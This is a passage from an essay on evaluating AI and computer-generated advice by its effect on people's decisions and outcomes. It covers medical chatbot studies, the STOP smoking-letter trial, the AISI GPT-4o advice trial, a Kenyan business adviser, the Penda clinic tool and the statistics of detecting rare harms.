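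Reading the conversations helps to locate such faults, but readers can interpret the same conversation differently. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) reused some of Bean and colleagues' conversations to judge the assistants' communication skills, using a method adapted from medical school admissions. When one assistant failed to respond, one rater thought it was a technical problem and the other considered it hostile.

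An experiment can separate the causes more cleanly by removing the conversation. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, with 600 people in Germany who had no professional medical training. Each participant read a real patient's description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again. The researchers had entered the symptoms themselves, so participants could not leave anything out.

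Participants' accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's advice but barely changed with ChatGPT's, going from 54.8% to 54.2%. ChatGPT had received the full description each time, so the users' incomplete messages can't explain its lack of effect. The text of the advice, or people's willingness to follow it, must have been part of the reason.

ChatGPT's advice made people more cautious. Among participants whose case called for self-care, 16.3% chose it before reading the advice and 8.1% chose it afterwards. With Ada, the share rose from 13.1% to 36.9%. In interviews with 24 other people, some said that a long list of possible illnesses had confused them, so they would see a doctor to be safe. One had been fairly sure that the symptoms weren't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first.

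Most people also kept their original decision, 83% in the ChatGPT group and 73% in the Ada group. Of the people who were wrong at first and then received correct advice from Ada, only 37% switched to the correct answer. Better advice would not have helped the others unless it had also been more convincing. But making an assistant more convincing is risky, because people would also follow its wrong advice more often.

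The same difficulty affects an obvious remedy for incomplete information, making the assistant ask more questions. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an assistant that either asked clarifying questions or did not. Some of its answers were designed to break a condition the user had set. People felt better understood and were more satisfied when the assistant asked questions, but they spent less time checking its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept an error in the part of the decision the assistant had asked about.

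These were not medical decisions, and people may check advice about chest pain more carefully. But asking a patient about a headache could improve the assistant's advice while making the patient less likely to notice a remaining error. A test of users' decisions would reflect both effects, whereas checking only whether the assistant asked good questions would miss the errors that patients overlook.

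### When the users are doctors

Early studies found that doctors gained little from using language models, which gives little support to the idea that people struggled with the assistants only because they lacked medical training. Bean and colleagues cite a randomised trial from 2024 in which Goh and colleagues found that access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In another study from that year, Brodeur and colleagues found that doctors with a model did only marginally better than doctors without one, and that both groups did worse than the model alone.

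Agarwal and colleagues had found something similar with images in 2023. Radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, although the AI did better than either group. This may be because the radiologists didn't know when to trust the software over their own judgment. Missing information is a less likely explanation, because a radiologist and the software can have access to the same X-ray.

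Doctors and patients can therefore get the same disappointing result for different reasons. A patient may not recognise the one important item in a list of possible illnesses, while a doctor may recognise it and still prefer their own diagnosis. The models have changed a great deal since these studies, so the results are now mainly of historical interest as measures of what AI can do for doctors. But the studies are still good evidence that researchers can't predict how well a doctor and a model will do together from how well the model does alone.

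### Ranking assistants by their users' decisions

Bean and colleagues' three assistants come out in a different order depending on where the measurement takes place:

| Group | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one in conversation | Relevant conditions per user's answer (95% interval) | Right course of action, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 | 64.7% |
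| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 | 55.5% |
| Control | – | – | 0.55–0.67 | – |

Working alone, Llama 3 was best at naming conditions and GPT-4o was best at choosing a course of action. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in the most conversations, though its users named the fewest relevant conditions. The margins of error for the three assistants overlap on both of these measures, so the study doesn't firmly rank them on either. But it gives no reason to expect the model that does best alone to also do best with users.

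A health service choosing one of the three assistants to offer the public should give most weight to the users' decisions, since those are the outcome it would get. The researchers assigned people to assistants at random, so the groups should have been alike, and a large enough difference between them could be attributed to the assistants. The developer of Command R+ would learn more from comparing the columns. The assistant already mentions the right conditions relatively often, so the developer might look first at how it presents them.

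A ranking by users' decisions also depends on the mix of cases. In Kopka and colleagues' experiment, 90.9% of people with an emergency case chose correctly after reading ChatGPT's advice, compared with 81.8% after Ada's. For self-care cases, the figures were 8.1% for ChatGPT and 36.9% for Ada. If nine in ten test cases were emergencies and the rest called for self-care, about 83% of ChatGPT's users would choose correctly, compared with about 77% of Ada's. If the cases were split equally, Ada would rank first, with about 59% to ChatGPT's 50%.

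The figures for emergencies are very uncertain, because the percentages suggest only about 22 people in each group. Even so, the example shows why an evaluator should report results for each kind of case, or choose a mix that matches what real users ask about. The same applies to kinds of user, since an assistant that gives a short list of technical terms might do well with nurses and badly with the general public, and an average over both groups would not show how well it works for either.

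### Objections to the Oxford study

The most common objection is that the models tested, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, date from 2024. Today's assistants know more medicine and reason better. Bean and colleagues accept that their results are only a lower bound on what newer models could achieve, but they say it is unclear whether better scores on medical tests will lead to better results with people or only widen the gap between the two.

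A GP on the team goes further in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, writing that studies of newer triage systems suggest the same problems remain. Tests without human users only weakly support that claim. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results for models from 2026 show that the mistakes models make in such a test can depend heavily on its format. Those results also cannot show what would happen in a conversation, because each model received a single message written by the researchers.

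The 2024 figures give some idea of how much users' answers could improve if the model's knowledge improved and nothing else changed. When GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition, users named one in their answers at most 53% of the time (34.5 ÷ 65.7). If GPT-4o had mentioned one in 94.7% of conversations, as often as when it worked alone, and users had passed it on at the same rate, at most about 50% of users would have named a relevant condition. That is close to the estimated 47% for the control group.

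Newer assistants may also explain themselves better, rank the possibilities more clearly or ask about the sudden headache, so users might now pass on more of what they read. A new experiment with people could show whether they do. According to a Reuters report, Newsmax's *Study* (2026), the team plans to repeat the study in other countries and languages, and over time.

Another objection is that the patients were invented. Participants could only report what was in the scenario, so if an assistant asked whether the pain got worse when they pressed on it, they might have had no answer, whereas a real patient could press and find out. This makes the test unfairly hard. But the scenario also gave participants a clear written description of their symptoms, which real patients have to put together for themselves, and that makes the test unfairly easy. We can't tell from the study which difference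 matters more.

The stakes were also low. Participants received £2.25 each, and none of them was in pain. Bean and colleagues say they used scenarios to limit the risk to participants, and acknowledge that this leaves out the urgency and stress of a real illness. Low motivation affected the control group too, so it doesn't obviously favour either group. It could still have distorted the comparison if bored participants skimmed the assistants' long replies but read the NHS website more carefully. Kopka and colleagues offered a bonus of only six cents for a correct final answer.

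Finally, the control group could search the internet, so the study compares assistants with what people in Britain already do. This is the more useful comparison for a health service with a good public website, but it doesn't show that an assistant is useless to someone with no other source of advice. In a country without such a website, the same assistant might do better relative to the control group.

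Some members of the control group also used an AI assistant, which the study did not prevent. Bean and colleagues point out that the comparison therefore measures the effect of telling people to use one. AI summaries in search results were still uncommon when they collected the data, so a control group today would probably get much more of its information from AI. A repeat of the study would need to record what people read, or it might compare one AI assistant with another.

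## Field trials of advice that people act on

Field trials test advice about real problems in participants' own lives or work, rather than about made-up scenarios. Researchers randomly assign people to different advice, then follow up to see what happened. Such trials predate chatbots. An early one, in Aberdeen, tested whether a computer-written letter could help people stop smoking.

### Letters to smokers

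The letters came from a system called STOP. *Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters* (Lennox, Osman and colleagues, 2001) describes the trial, which had 2,553 participants from six general practices. They all filled in a questionnaire about how much they smoked, what they liked and disliked about smoking, and whether they intended to quit. The program used the answers to put each smoker into one of seven categories and choose the text, following rules that experts on smoking had helped to write. Someone with no wish to stop got a letter that accepted this and gave reasons why they could succeed if they ever tried. Someone thinking of stopping in the next six months got help with planning, such as choosing a date.

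A third of the participants received one of these tailored letters. Another third received a standard letter, which the team made by running a blank questionnaire through the same program. The rest received only a note thanking them for taking part.

Six months later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had smoked at all in the past seven days. If someone said no, the researchers tested their saliva for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. They counted anyone they couldn't reach, or whose claim they couldn't confirm, as still smoking.

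| Letter | Participants | Confirmed quitters | Quit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored | 857 | 30 | 3.5% |
| Standard | 846 | 37 | 4.4% |
| Thank-you note only | 850 | 22 | 2.6% |

The tailored letters did slightly worse than the standard one, but the difference was only seven people and could easily be chance. Lennox and colleagues concluded that the standard letter worked. That conclusion is a little generous, because their estimate of the letter's effect, after adjusting for differences between the groups, ranged from a 4% reduction in quitting to a 186% increase.

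If the researchers had relied on people's own reports, they would have counted 154 quitters instead of 89. Of the other 65, 33 had started smoking again before they could give a sample, and nine gave a sample that did not support their claim. Most of the rest refused the test, did not respond or never found a time for it. People's memories of the letters were also unreliable. A fifth of those who had received only the thank-you note said they remembered getting a letter about stopping smoking.

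The saliva test also helps explain why earlier trials had much higher quit rates. Two studies of computer-written letters had reported rates of 19% and 25%, but they relied on participants' own reports of quitting and left out dropouts. One based its result on light smokers who already intended to quit. Lennox and colleagues say the same methods would have given their trial a rate of 20% or more.

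People seemed to value the tailored letters more. They were more likely to remember getting one (64% against 46%) and to have kept it (29% against 19%), although they did not find it more useful or relevant. An evaluation based only on whether people kept their letters would have favored the tailored version.

Lennox and colleagues suspect that the tailoring removed useful advice. The standard letter gave everyone practical advice on preparing to quit, while many tailored letters offered encouragement instead. Like Young's program for writing instructions, STOP omitted content based on predictions of what the reader needed, and those predictions may have been wrong.

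Tailoring may still work in some cases. *Study protocol for iQuit in Practice* cites a later review of 25 trials with 28,189 people, in which tailored material increased quitting by about 31%. The evidence was strongest in comparisons with no material at all, but those comparisons can't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of getting any advice.

### Control and real-world context

Ehud Reiter, who led the work on the STOP software, later used its trial, which cost £75,000 and took 20 months, to explain what researchers gain from such a study. In *Task-Based Evaluation of NLG Systems* (2011), he distinguishes between control (comparing a text with an alternative while keeping other influences as equal as possible) and real-world context (testing it on real users doing a real task in the usual place). The STOP trial had both, but most evaluations have to give up some of one to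 get the other.

The test of BT-45 with intensive care staff controlled well for differences between participants. Each of the 35 doctors and nurses worked through 24 scenarios in a mix of graphs, expert texts and computer texts, so a very skilled doctor raised the scores of all three formats by about the same amount. The STOP trial could not compare letters within the same smoker, because someone who quits after one letter can't quit again after another. Each of the 2,553 participants provided a single result, whether they quit, and only 89 did. Their health, their personality and the people they lived with probably affected that result more than four small pages of text.

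The project team installed its next system, BT-Nurse, on the ward because the medical staff involved objected to another test elsewhere. Nurses used it for babies in their care. The test cost about £50,000 and took 18 months, partly because a software engineer had to spend a year making the program reliable enough for a hospital. The ethics committee required a research nurse to check every summary before the duty nurse saw it, and the research nurse never found one that could have harmed a baby. Most nurses said the summaries were helpful, but the test had no comparison group and did not measure the care, so it could not show whether the babies were any better off.

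Reiter says he would once have put control first but was starting to lean towards real-world context. His main reason is that a system can look good in a laboratory and be useless outside it. He has also found that people using a system in their real work make more insightful comments on how to improve it. He notes that academic reviewers tend to push researchers towards control, because they complain about missing controls and rarely about artificial settings.

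His argument is convincing when the aim is to find faults, but weaker when it is to show that advice helped, because some people improve without advice. In Aberdeen, 2.6% of the people who got only a thank-you note quit. Without that group, the researchers could have credited the standard letter with all 37 of its quitters, though the comparison suggests it was responsible for about 15.

### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

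The UK AI Security Institute used this design in a trial of a general-purpose assistant. In July 2025, Luettgau and colleagues recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about that part of their life. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups.

People in eight of the groups discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. These groups covered every combination of three settings: whether the model's instructions emphasised safety, whether they asked for specific, practical advice, and whether the model could see the participant's personal details and answers. The ninth group, the control, talked to the same model about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later to report what they had done and how they felt.

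Among people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. Giving the model personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other two settings made no detectable difference. People were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them.

Luettgau and colleagues thought people might follow advice only when little depended on it. They had a model judge rate how consequential each conversation's main piece of advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. Advice about reading or a small purchase was rated lowest, and advice about decisions such as marriage, divorce or a major career change was rated highest. They found no link between these ratings and whether people followed the advice. Even when the stakes were high or very high, more than 60% said they had followed it.

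The severity of the problem mattered a little more. People were most likely to follow advice on problems of intermediate severity, but 62% of those who rated their problem as very severe still followed the advice.

Luettgau and colleagues see this as a safety concern, because users don't seem to become more careful when a mistake would do them more harm. The trial gives only limited support for that. The researchers did not experimentally vary the stakes, and most participants brought fairly minor problems. More importantly, following high-stakes advice is a mistake only if the advice is bad, and very little of it was. "See a doctor about that lump" is high-stakes advice that people should follow. To find out whether people are too trusting, researchers would need to compare how they respond to good and bad advice on equally serious matters.

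### Well-being after the conversation

The researchers measured well-being by combining ten questionnaires, on subjects including mood, sleep, physical symptoms, social life and work, into one score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group, by 0.09 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). This difference may come as much from the pleasure of talking about a hobby as from the discomfort of talking about a problem. Two to three weeks later, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, and the interval included zero.

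Personal information helped slightly here too. People whose assistant had it scored 0.05 higher at follow-up than those whose assistant did not, but they still did no better than the people who had talked about hobbies.

People who followed the advice said it had made them feel better, rating it about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't followed it. Their well-being scores had also improved more. Both differences also appeared in the control group, between people who followed tips about their hobbies and people who didn't, and the difference in well-being was, if anything, larger there. Without the control group, the results would have looked like good evidence that the advice worked. People who follow advice may simply be more motivated to change things, or more inclined to tell researchers that things are going well.

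Luettgau and colleagues also looked for harm to a minority of participants, using two short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety. They counted people whose score had moved above the clinical threshold or risen by at least two points. About 6% to 8% of participants in each condition, including the hobby group, had got worse by these measures.

This is reassuring about discussing problems compared with discussing hobbies, but it is weaker evidence about AI assistants in general, because everyone in the trial had talked to one. Some people's mental health gets worse in any three-week period, and the questionnaires are so short that a slightly different answer to one question can move someone over the threshold. Comparison with a group that had no conversation would have shown how much of the 6% to 8% was due to these causes.

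### How much the AISI trial can tell us

The headline figure of 75.6% is self-reported, and there is reason for caution. In STOP, a good number of smokers who said they had quit could not prove it, and others remembered letters they had never received. Participants in the AISI trial also knew that the researchers were interested in whether they had followed the advice. Most personal advice has no equivalent of a saliva test to check whether people acted on it. Researchers could ask for a copy of a job application, but they would have trouble checking whether someone had been more patient with their sister.

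Some people would also have done what the assistant suggested without being told. If someone already meant to see a doctor and the assistant agreed, they could truthfully say they followed its advice, although it changed nothing. Asking people about their plans before the conversation would make it easier to tell whether the advice changed what they did.

The hobby group helps with some of this, because its members had the same reasons to exaggerate. But GPT-4o gave them about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange, even though nobody had asked it to advise them. The trial therefore compares advice on problems with a friendly chat that included tips about hobbies. It can show that the first did no more for well-being than the second, but not whether either was better than talking to a friend or doing nothing.

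The conversations were also shorter and safer than many in real life. Participants had one 20-minute session and came from the general population rather than from people in crisis, and a filter removed potentially harmful replies. Luettgau and colleagues say that the results should not reassure anyone about vulnerable people who talk to a chatbot for months. They add that their personalisation was very basic. An assistant that remembers hundreds of conversations might have more influence than one given questionnaire answers.

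A longer study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), did not find a lasting benefit either. Researchers had people talk to an AI repeatedly over a month and randomly varied how much it tried to form a relationship with them. The more relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 percentage points, but the effect faded with repeated use, and people's psychological and social health did not improve. The study was more about companionship than advice, but it makes it less likely that the AISI trial missed a benefit only because it was too short.

 

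### Business advice in Kenya

Success is easier to define for a business than for a relationship. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) measured how an adviser based on GPT-4 affected the revenues and profits of small businesses in Kenya. The 640 participants ran businesses such as poultry farms, fast-food stalls and computer shops. Half of them could ask the adviser anything over WhatsApp, and it replied to each question with three to five practical suggestions. The researchers had given it information about local conditions, so it might suggest a savings group instead of venture capital to an owner who needed money.

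The other half received a standard business guide. The researchers expected the guide to have almost no effect, since earlier studies had found that people rarely use such guides. They included it so that the control group would feel they had received something too and would be less likely to answer the surveys differently. Only one person in the trial mentioned the guide when describing changes to their business.

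The researchers surveyed everyone three times before the trial and four times in the two months after it began. They combined weekly and monthly revenue and profits into a single index, because small businesses' earnings vary a lot from week to week. They published their analysis plan in advance, including the comparison between stronger and weaker businesses.

On average, the adviser had no detectable effect. But *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version of the study, reports that businesses doing poorly at the start did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those doing well may have gained over 15%.

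Otis and colleagues analysed the messages and found no sign that the stronger owners had asked better questions or received better advice. The weaker owners were just as likely to change something because of the advice. The two groups differed in which suggestions they chose from the two dozen or so that the average owner received. Weaker owners were especially likely to cut prices and spend more on advertising, which can easily lose money. Stronger owners picked changes that suited their business, such as a new detergent for a car wash or another source of power during blackouts.

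This part of the analysis was exploratory and relied on the owners' own reports of their changes and earnings. If the explanation is right, though, neither a rubric nor a count of how often owners followed the advice would have revealed the problem. Advice such as "lower your prices" may be good for one shop and ruinous for another, but an expert grading the messages would have given both groups' advice similar marks. Both groups also followed the advice about equally often.

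In some other workplaces, AI has helped the weakest workers most. *Verified, not generated* (2026) gives the example of a customer support assistant that was trained on the best agents' conversations and passed their methods on to beginners. It suggests that the gap between stronger and weaker users tends to widen when they have to decide for themselves which advice to accept, as most people do when they ask a chatbot about their own lives.

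### A second opinion in the clinic

The largest of these trials tested advice to clinicians. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of training and a year's internship. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow if it has a comment that the officer can ignore, and red if it has a warning that the officer must read before continuing. Even after a red warning, the officer makes the decision.

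In the first version of the tool, officers had to click a button to get advice. They did so in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct comments. Advice was of little use if the officer never saw it or saw it after explaining the treatment to the patient, so Penda made the tool check the notes automatically as the officer moved from one field to the next.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the AI tool. Independent physicians reviewed notes from the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers with the tool. Every officer with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose officers had the tool said they were not feeling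 better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

The authors worked for Penda and OpenAI, so the independent reviewers were important. But the reviewers could judge only what was in the notes. A tool that reminds officers to write down a patient's history will make some visits look better even if the officer would have asked the same questions without it. Korom and colleagues also had language models review the visits. GPT-4.1's reviews showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' reviews, so a team that relied on GPT-4.1 would have reported a larger benefit.

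*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial that measured patient outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. The main outcome was expert-judged treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients whose officers had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose officers did not (2.0%).

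These raw figures slightly favour the officers without the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group. The adjustment matters because the researchers randomised officers, not patients, which left some clinics very unbalanced. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. If patients at the first clinic were sicker, the AI group would look worse regardless of the tool's effect. The adjusted result is still uncertain and is compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds. The trial therefore neither showed nor ruled out a useful benefit to patients.

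The notes improved again. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits more often judged the diagnosis, treatment plan and record appropriate when the officer had used the tool. But officers prescribed antibiotics correctly about as often in both groups, and patients were equally satisfied.

Officers often did not fully follow the tool's recommendations. The experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed 19.5% of the warnings fully and 57.3% partly, so the compliance rate is either 19.5% or 76.8%, depending on whether partial compliance counts. The AISI trial's 75.6% could likewise include many people who did only part of what the assistant suggested.

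Better notes may not lead to better outcomes partly because many patients in primary care recover anyway. Serious outcomes are rare, and the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* says a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions. The 14-day limit also leaves out some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer at a Nairobi clinic who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The officer said she would have missed it without the tool. Finding the defect could matter for the rest of the child's life, but even without the referral, the child might well have seemed fine two weeks later.

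### Choosing the measure and the wait

These studies differ as much in what they measured as in the advice they tested:

| Study | Who designed it | Main measure | Time to follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | Doctors working with the software team | No smoking for seven days, confirmed by a saliva test | Six months |
| AISI trial | Researchers at a government institute | People's own reports of following advice and of well-being | Two to three weeks |
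| Kenyan business adviser | Business school researchers | Revenue and profits, as reported by owners | Up to two months |
| Penda's first study | Penda and OpenAI | Errors that physicians found in the notes | None for errors |
| Penda's randomised trial | Academic and medical researchers, with Penda staff | Treatment failure, as judged by experts | 14 days |

The measures that were quickest to collect gave the most favourable results. At Penda, every officer surveyed praised the tool and the reviewers found fewer errors, but the trial did not show that fewer patients had a treatment failure. In Aberdeen, the number of people confirmed to have quit was 42% lower than the number who said they had. The quick measures are still useful, because fewer errors in the notes are a good reason to run a trial, and a poor result would have saved the cost of one.

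People who design a study choose a measure that answers their own question. Penda and OpenAI wanted to know whether the tool prevented mistakes, and reviewing notes was a reasonable way to find out. A patient would care more about getting better. The doctors who designed the STOP trial chose a measure their own profession would accept, and by that measure their colleagues' new software was no better than a standard letter. A software team working alone might have measured how many people kept the letter.

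After six months, the STOP researchers could tell lasting quitters from people who had stopped for a weekend, but researchers also lose participants during a long wait. Other events in people's lives also make a small effect harder to see, even though randomisation should spread those events about equally between the groups.

The AISI trial measured everyone's well-being after the same interval and on the same scale, whether they had asked about back pain, a promotion or a marriage. A person who took good advice to raise a problem with their partner might well feel worse three weeks later. Researchers could ask each participant at the start what they hoped would change, and check later whether it had. This would suit personal advice better than a general score, but people might set easy goals or change their minds about what they wanted. For example, someone who asked for help leaving a job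 might, after talking it over, be glad to have stayed.

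## What the size and design of a trial can detect

AISI found that discussing a personal problem with GPT-4o had no lasting effect on average, and that similar shares of people got worse in every group. A careful trial can produce results like these even if the assistant seriously harms some users. The trial may be too small to detect a rare harm, or many small gains may offset one person's large loss in the average. Some harms appear only after follow-up ends. In AISI's trial, a filter also removed dangerous replies before anyone read them.

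### When nobody comes to harm

Suppose 2,302 people, the number in AISI's trial, use an assistant and none comes to serious harm. The risk could be zero, or it could be small and they were lucky. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains how to put an upper limit on such a risk. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications in their own operations.

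If each person's risk is p, each has a chance of 1 − p of avoiding harm. The chance that all n people avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ, as long as the cases are independent. The upper limit is the risk at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. For 2,302 people the limit is 3/2,302, or about 0.13%. A risk of that size would harm about 1,300 of every million users. The approximation is good even for small samples. With 20 people it gives 15%, and the exact figure is 14%.

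Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gallbladder. None of the series included a blood vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb, but the upper limits on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12%. A limit of 12% corresponds to a series of only about 25 operations.

Small studies of AI systems have the same problem. In *AI-guided digital intervention with physiological monitoring reduces intrusive memories after experimental trauma* (2025), an AI guide gave instructions to 100 participants, and the researchers read every conversation and found nothing harmful or offensive. By the rule of three, up to 3% of people could still encounter such content. Counting the roughly 400 conversations that raters graded would lower the limit to 0.75%, but conversations with the same person are not independent,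 since someone who mentions self-harm in one is more likely to mention it in the next.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 60 of the 2,302 people had an eating disorder and no harm was recorded among them, their risk could still be as high as 5%.

Researchers planning a study can turn the calculation around and ask how many people they need for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case:

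n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

*A pilot study of safety of sulfamethoxazole, trimethoprim and guaifenesin*, which tested a treatment for bronchitis, used this formula with an expected rate of 6% and calculated a required sample of 48.4 patients. For a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000, the formula gives about 30,000 people. A trial the size of AISI's would have a 21% chance of including at least one such case.

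The upper limit is not an estimate of the risk. An assistant tested on 100 people has a limit of 3%, and one tested on 3,000 has a limit of 0.1%, but this doesn't make the second assistant safer. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* therefore warns against using the rule to compare treatments, and adds that multiplying several upper limits makes the result more pessimistic than intended. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends starting from what is already known about the risk and reporting the whole range of plausible values. This is better for decisions, although people may disagree about what is already known about a new assistant.

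### Telling harm from ordinary bad luck

One case of harm proves little if the same harm also happens to people who never used the assistant. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* planned to follow 1,250 patients given an inhaled painkiller. If none had liver problems, the rule of three would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 cases were expected even without the drug, so the study added a comparison group of about the same size and another of 10,000 patients from a different period.

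A comparison needs far more people than a search for a single case. The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If the harm occurs at rate p₁ in the control group and p₂ in the other, each group needs about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 in 1,000 requires 7.84 × 0.002995 ÷ 0.000001, or about 23,500 people in each group.

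| Rise in the rate of harm | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 2 in 100 | 2,300 |
| 7 in 100 to 8 in 100 | 10,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |

The first two rows both describe one extra person harmed in every hundred. The second needs nearly five times as many participants because the harm is already common, which makes the extra cases harder to distinguish from chance variation.

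The size of the trial limits what can be concluded from AISI's finding that about 6% to 8% of people in every group got worse. Luettgau and colleagues chose a sample size similar to those of earlier studies rather than doing a formal power calculation. Only one of the nine groups talked about a hobby, so about 256 people served as the comparison for the 2,046 who received advice on a problem. If 7% of the hobby group got worse, about 12% of those who received advice would have had to get worse for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would more likely than not have missed a rise to 10%.

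Splitting participants equally between advice and hobbies would have lowered the smallest detectable figure from 12% to about 10%. AISI had good reason to split them unequally, because it wanted to compare different versions of the assistant. But a finding of "no difference between the groups" is much weaker evidence of safety than one might expect from a sample of 2,302.

### Averages that hide a large loss

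Even a very large trial can miss harm if it reports only an average. Imagine that 99 people each gain one unit of well-being from an assistant's advice, and one person loses 50:

(99 × 1 − 50) ÷ 100 = +0.49

The average is positive, and the typical person gains one unit. If the true risk of losing 50 units is 1 in 100, a trial with 100 people has a 37% chance of including nobody who suffers that loss, and its average result would then be +1. A researcher who removed the −50 as an outlier would get the same average.

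Analysing subgroups can help if the people who end up worse off have something in common, as in the Kenyan trial, where they ran the weaker businesses. But each half of a sample gives a less precise result than the whole. Detecting a difference between two halves takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

Researchers who try many subgroups are also likely to find differences that aren't real. With 20 independent comparisons and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Strictly correcting for this would nearly double the number of people needed for each comparison. The Kenyan team avoided much of this problem by choosing its main comparison in advance, but that only works when researchers can guess who will end up worse off.

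Another option is to give losses more weight than gains. If a loss counts twice as much as a gain of the same size, the average in the example falls from +0.49 to −0.01, and the advice looks slightly harmful. The data can't show whether two is the right weight, so someone has to decide how many slightly better weeks would make up for one person losing their job. A heavier weight also makes the result depend more on a few people, so the trial has to be larger to give a stable answer.

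To measure individual harm, AISI's researchers counted how many people got worse by more than a set threshold. In the example, counting everyone who lost at least five units would reveal the person who lost 50. But this method misses smaller changes. If advice made everyone slightly worse off, and the scores followed a bell curve with 7% of people normally past the threshold, detecting the change by counting cases would take about 3.6 times as many people as comparing averages.

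The choice of threshold can also exclude the people most at risk. Each of AISI's two screening questionnaires has a maximum score of 6, so someone who started at 5 or 6 could neither rise by two points nor cross the clinical threshold of 3. The most depressed or anxious participants therefore could not count as having got worse on that questionnaire, even if their symptoms worsened.

### When 99.9% is not good enough

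Reiter argues that safety evaluation should look at the worst cases. If a medical system gives good output 99.9% of the time and harmful output 0.1% of the time, he writes, "this is not acceptable". Developers can estimate average performance from a representative sample of questions, but to evaluate safety they also have to look for failures in unusual cases and under deliberate attack. Such failures are hard to predict in a neural network, so he expects developers will almost certainly also need to monitor systems in use.

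In AISI's trial, reviewers judged 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages potentially harmful, almost exactly the rate in Reiter's example. Luettgau and colleagues call this rate "reassuringly low". They and Reiter disagree partly because he is writing about medicine, while most of AISI's participants had fairly minor problems. The rate also depends on whether harm is counted per message or per person. Because a conversation contains many messages, 0.96% of people would have received at least one such message, about ten times the rate per message.

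Reiter does not say what rate he would accept, and 0.1% must be acceptable for some kinds of harm. Many patients would accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of an unnecessary GP appointment in return for quick advice, but few would accept the same chance of being told to sleep off a stroke. What is acceptable also depends on the alternatives, since doctors and websites give harmful advice too. His argument is most convincing as a reason to examine the other 0.1% before treating 99.9% as a safety result. At a 0.1% rate of harm, a service that answered a million questions a day would give 1,000 harmful answers.

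### Advice that people ignore

Advice, even harmful advice, has no effect on readers who ignore it. If only half of the readers follow a piece of advice, its average effect is half what it would be if everyone did. The trial then needs four times as many people, because the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. For example, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 390 people per group. If only half follow the advice, the difference falls to 0.1 and each group needs about 1,570.

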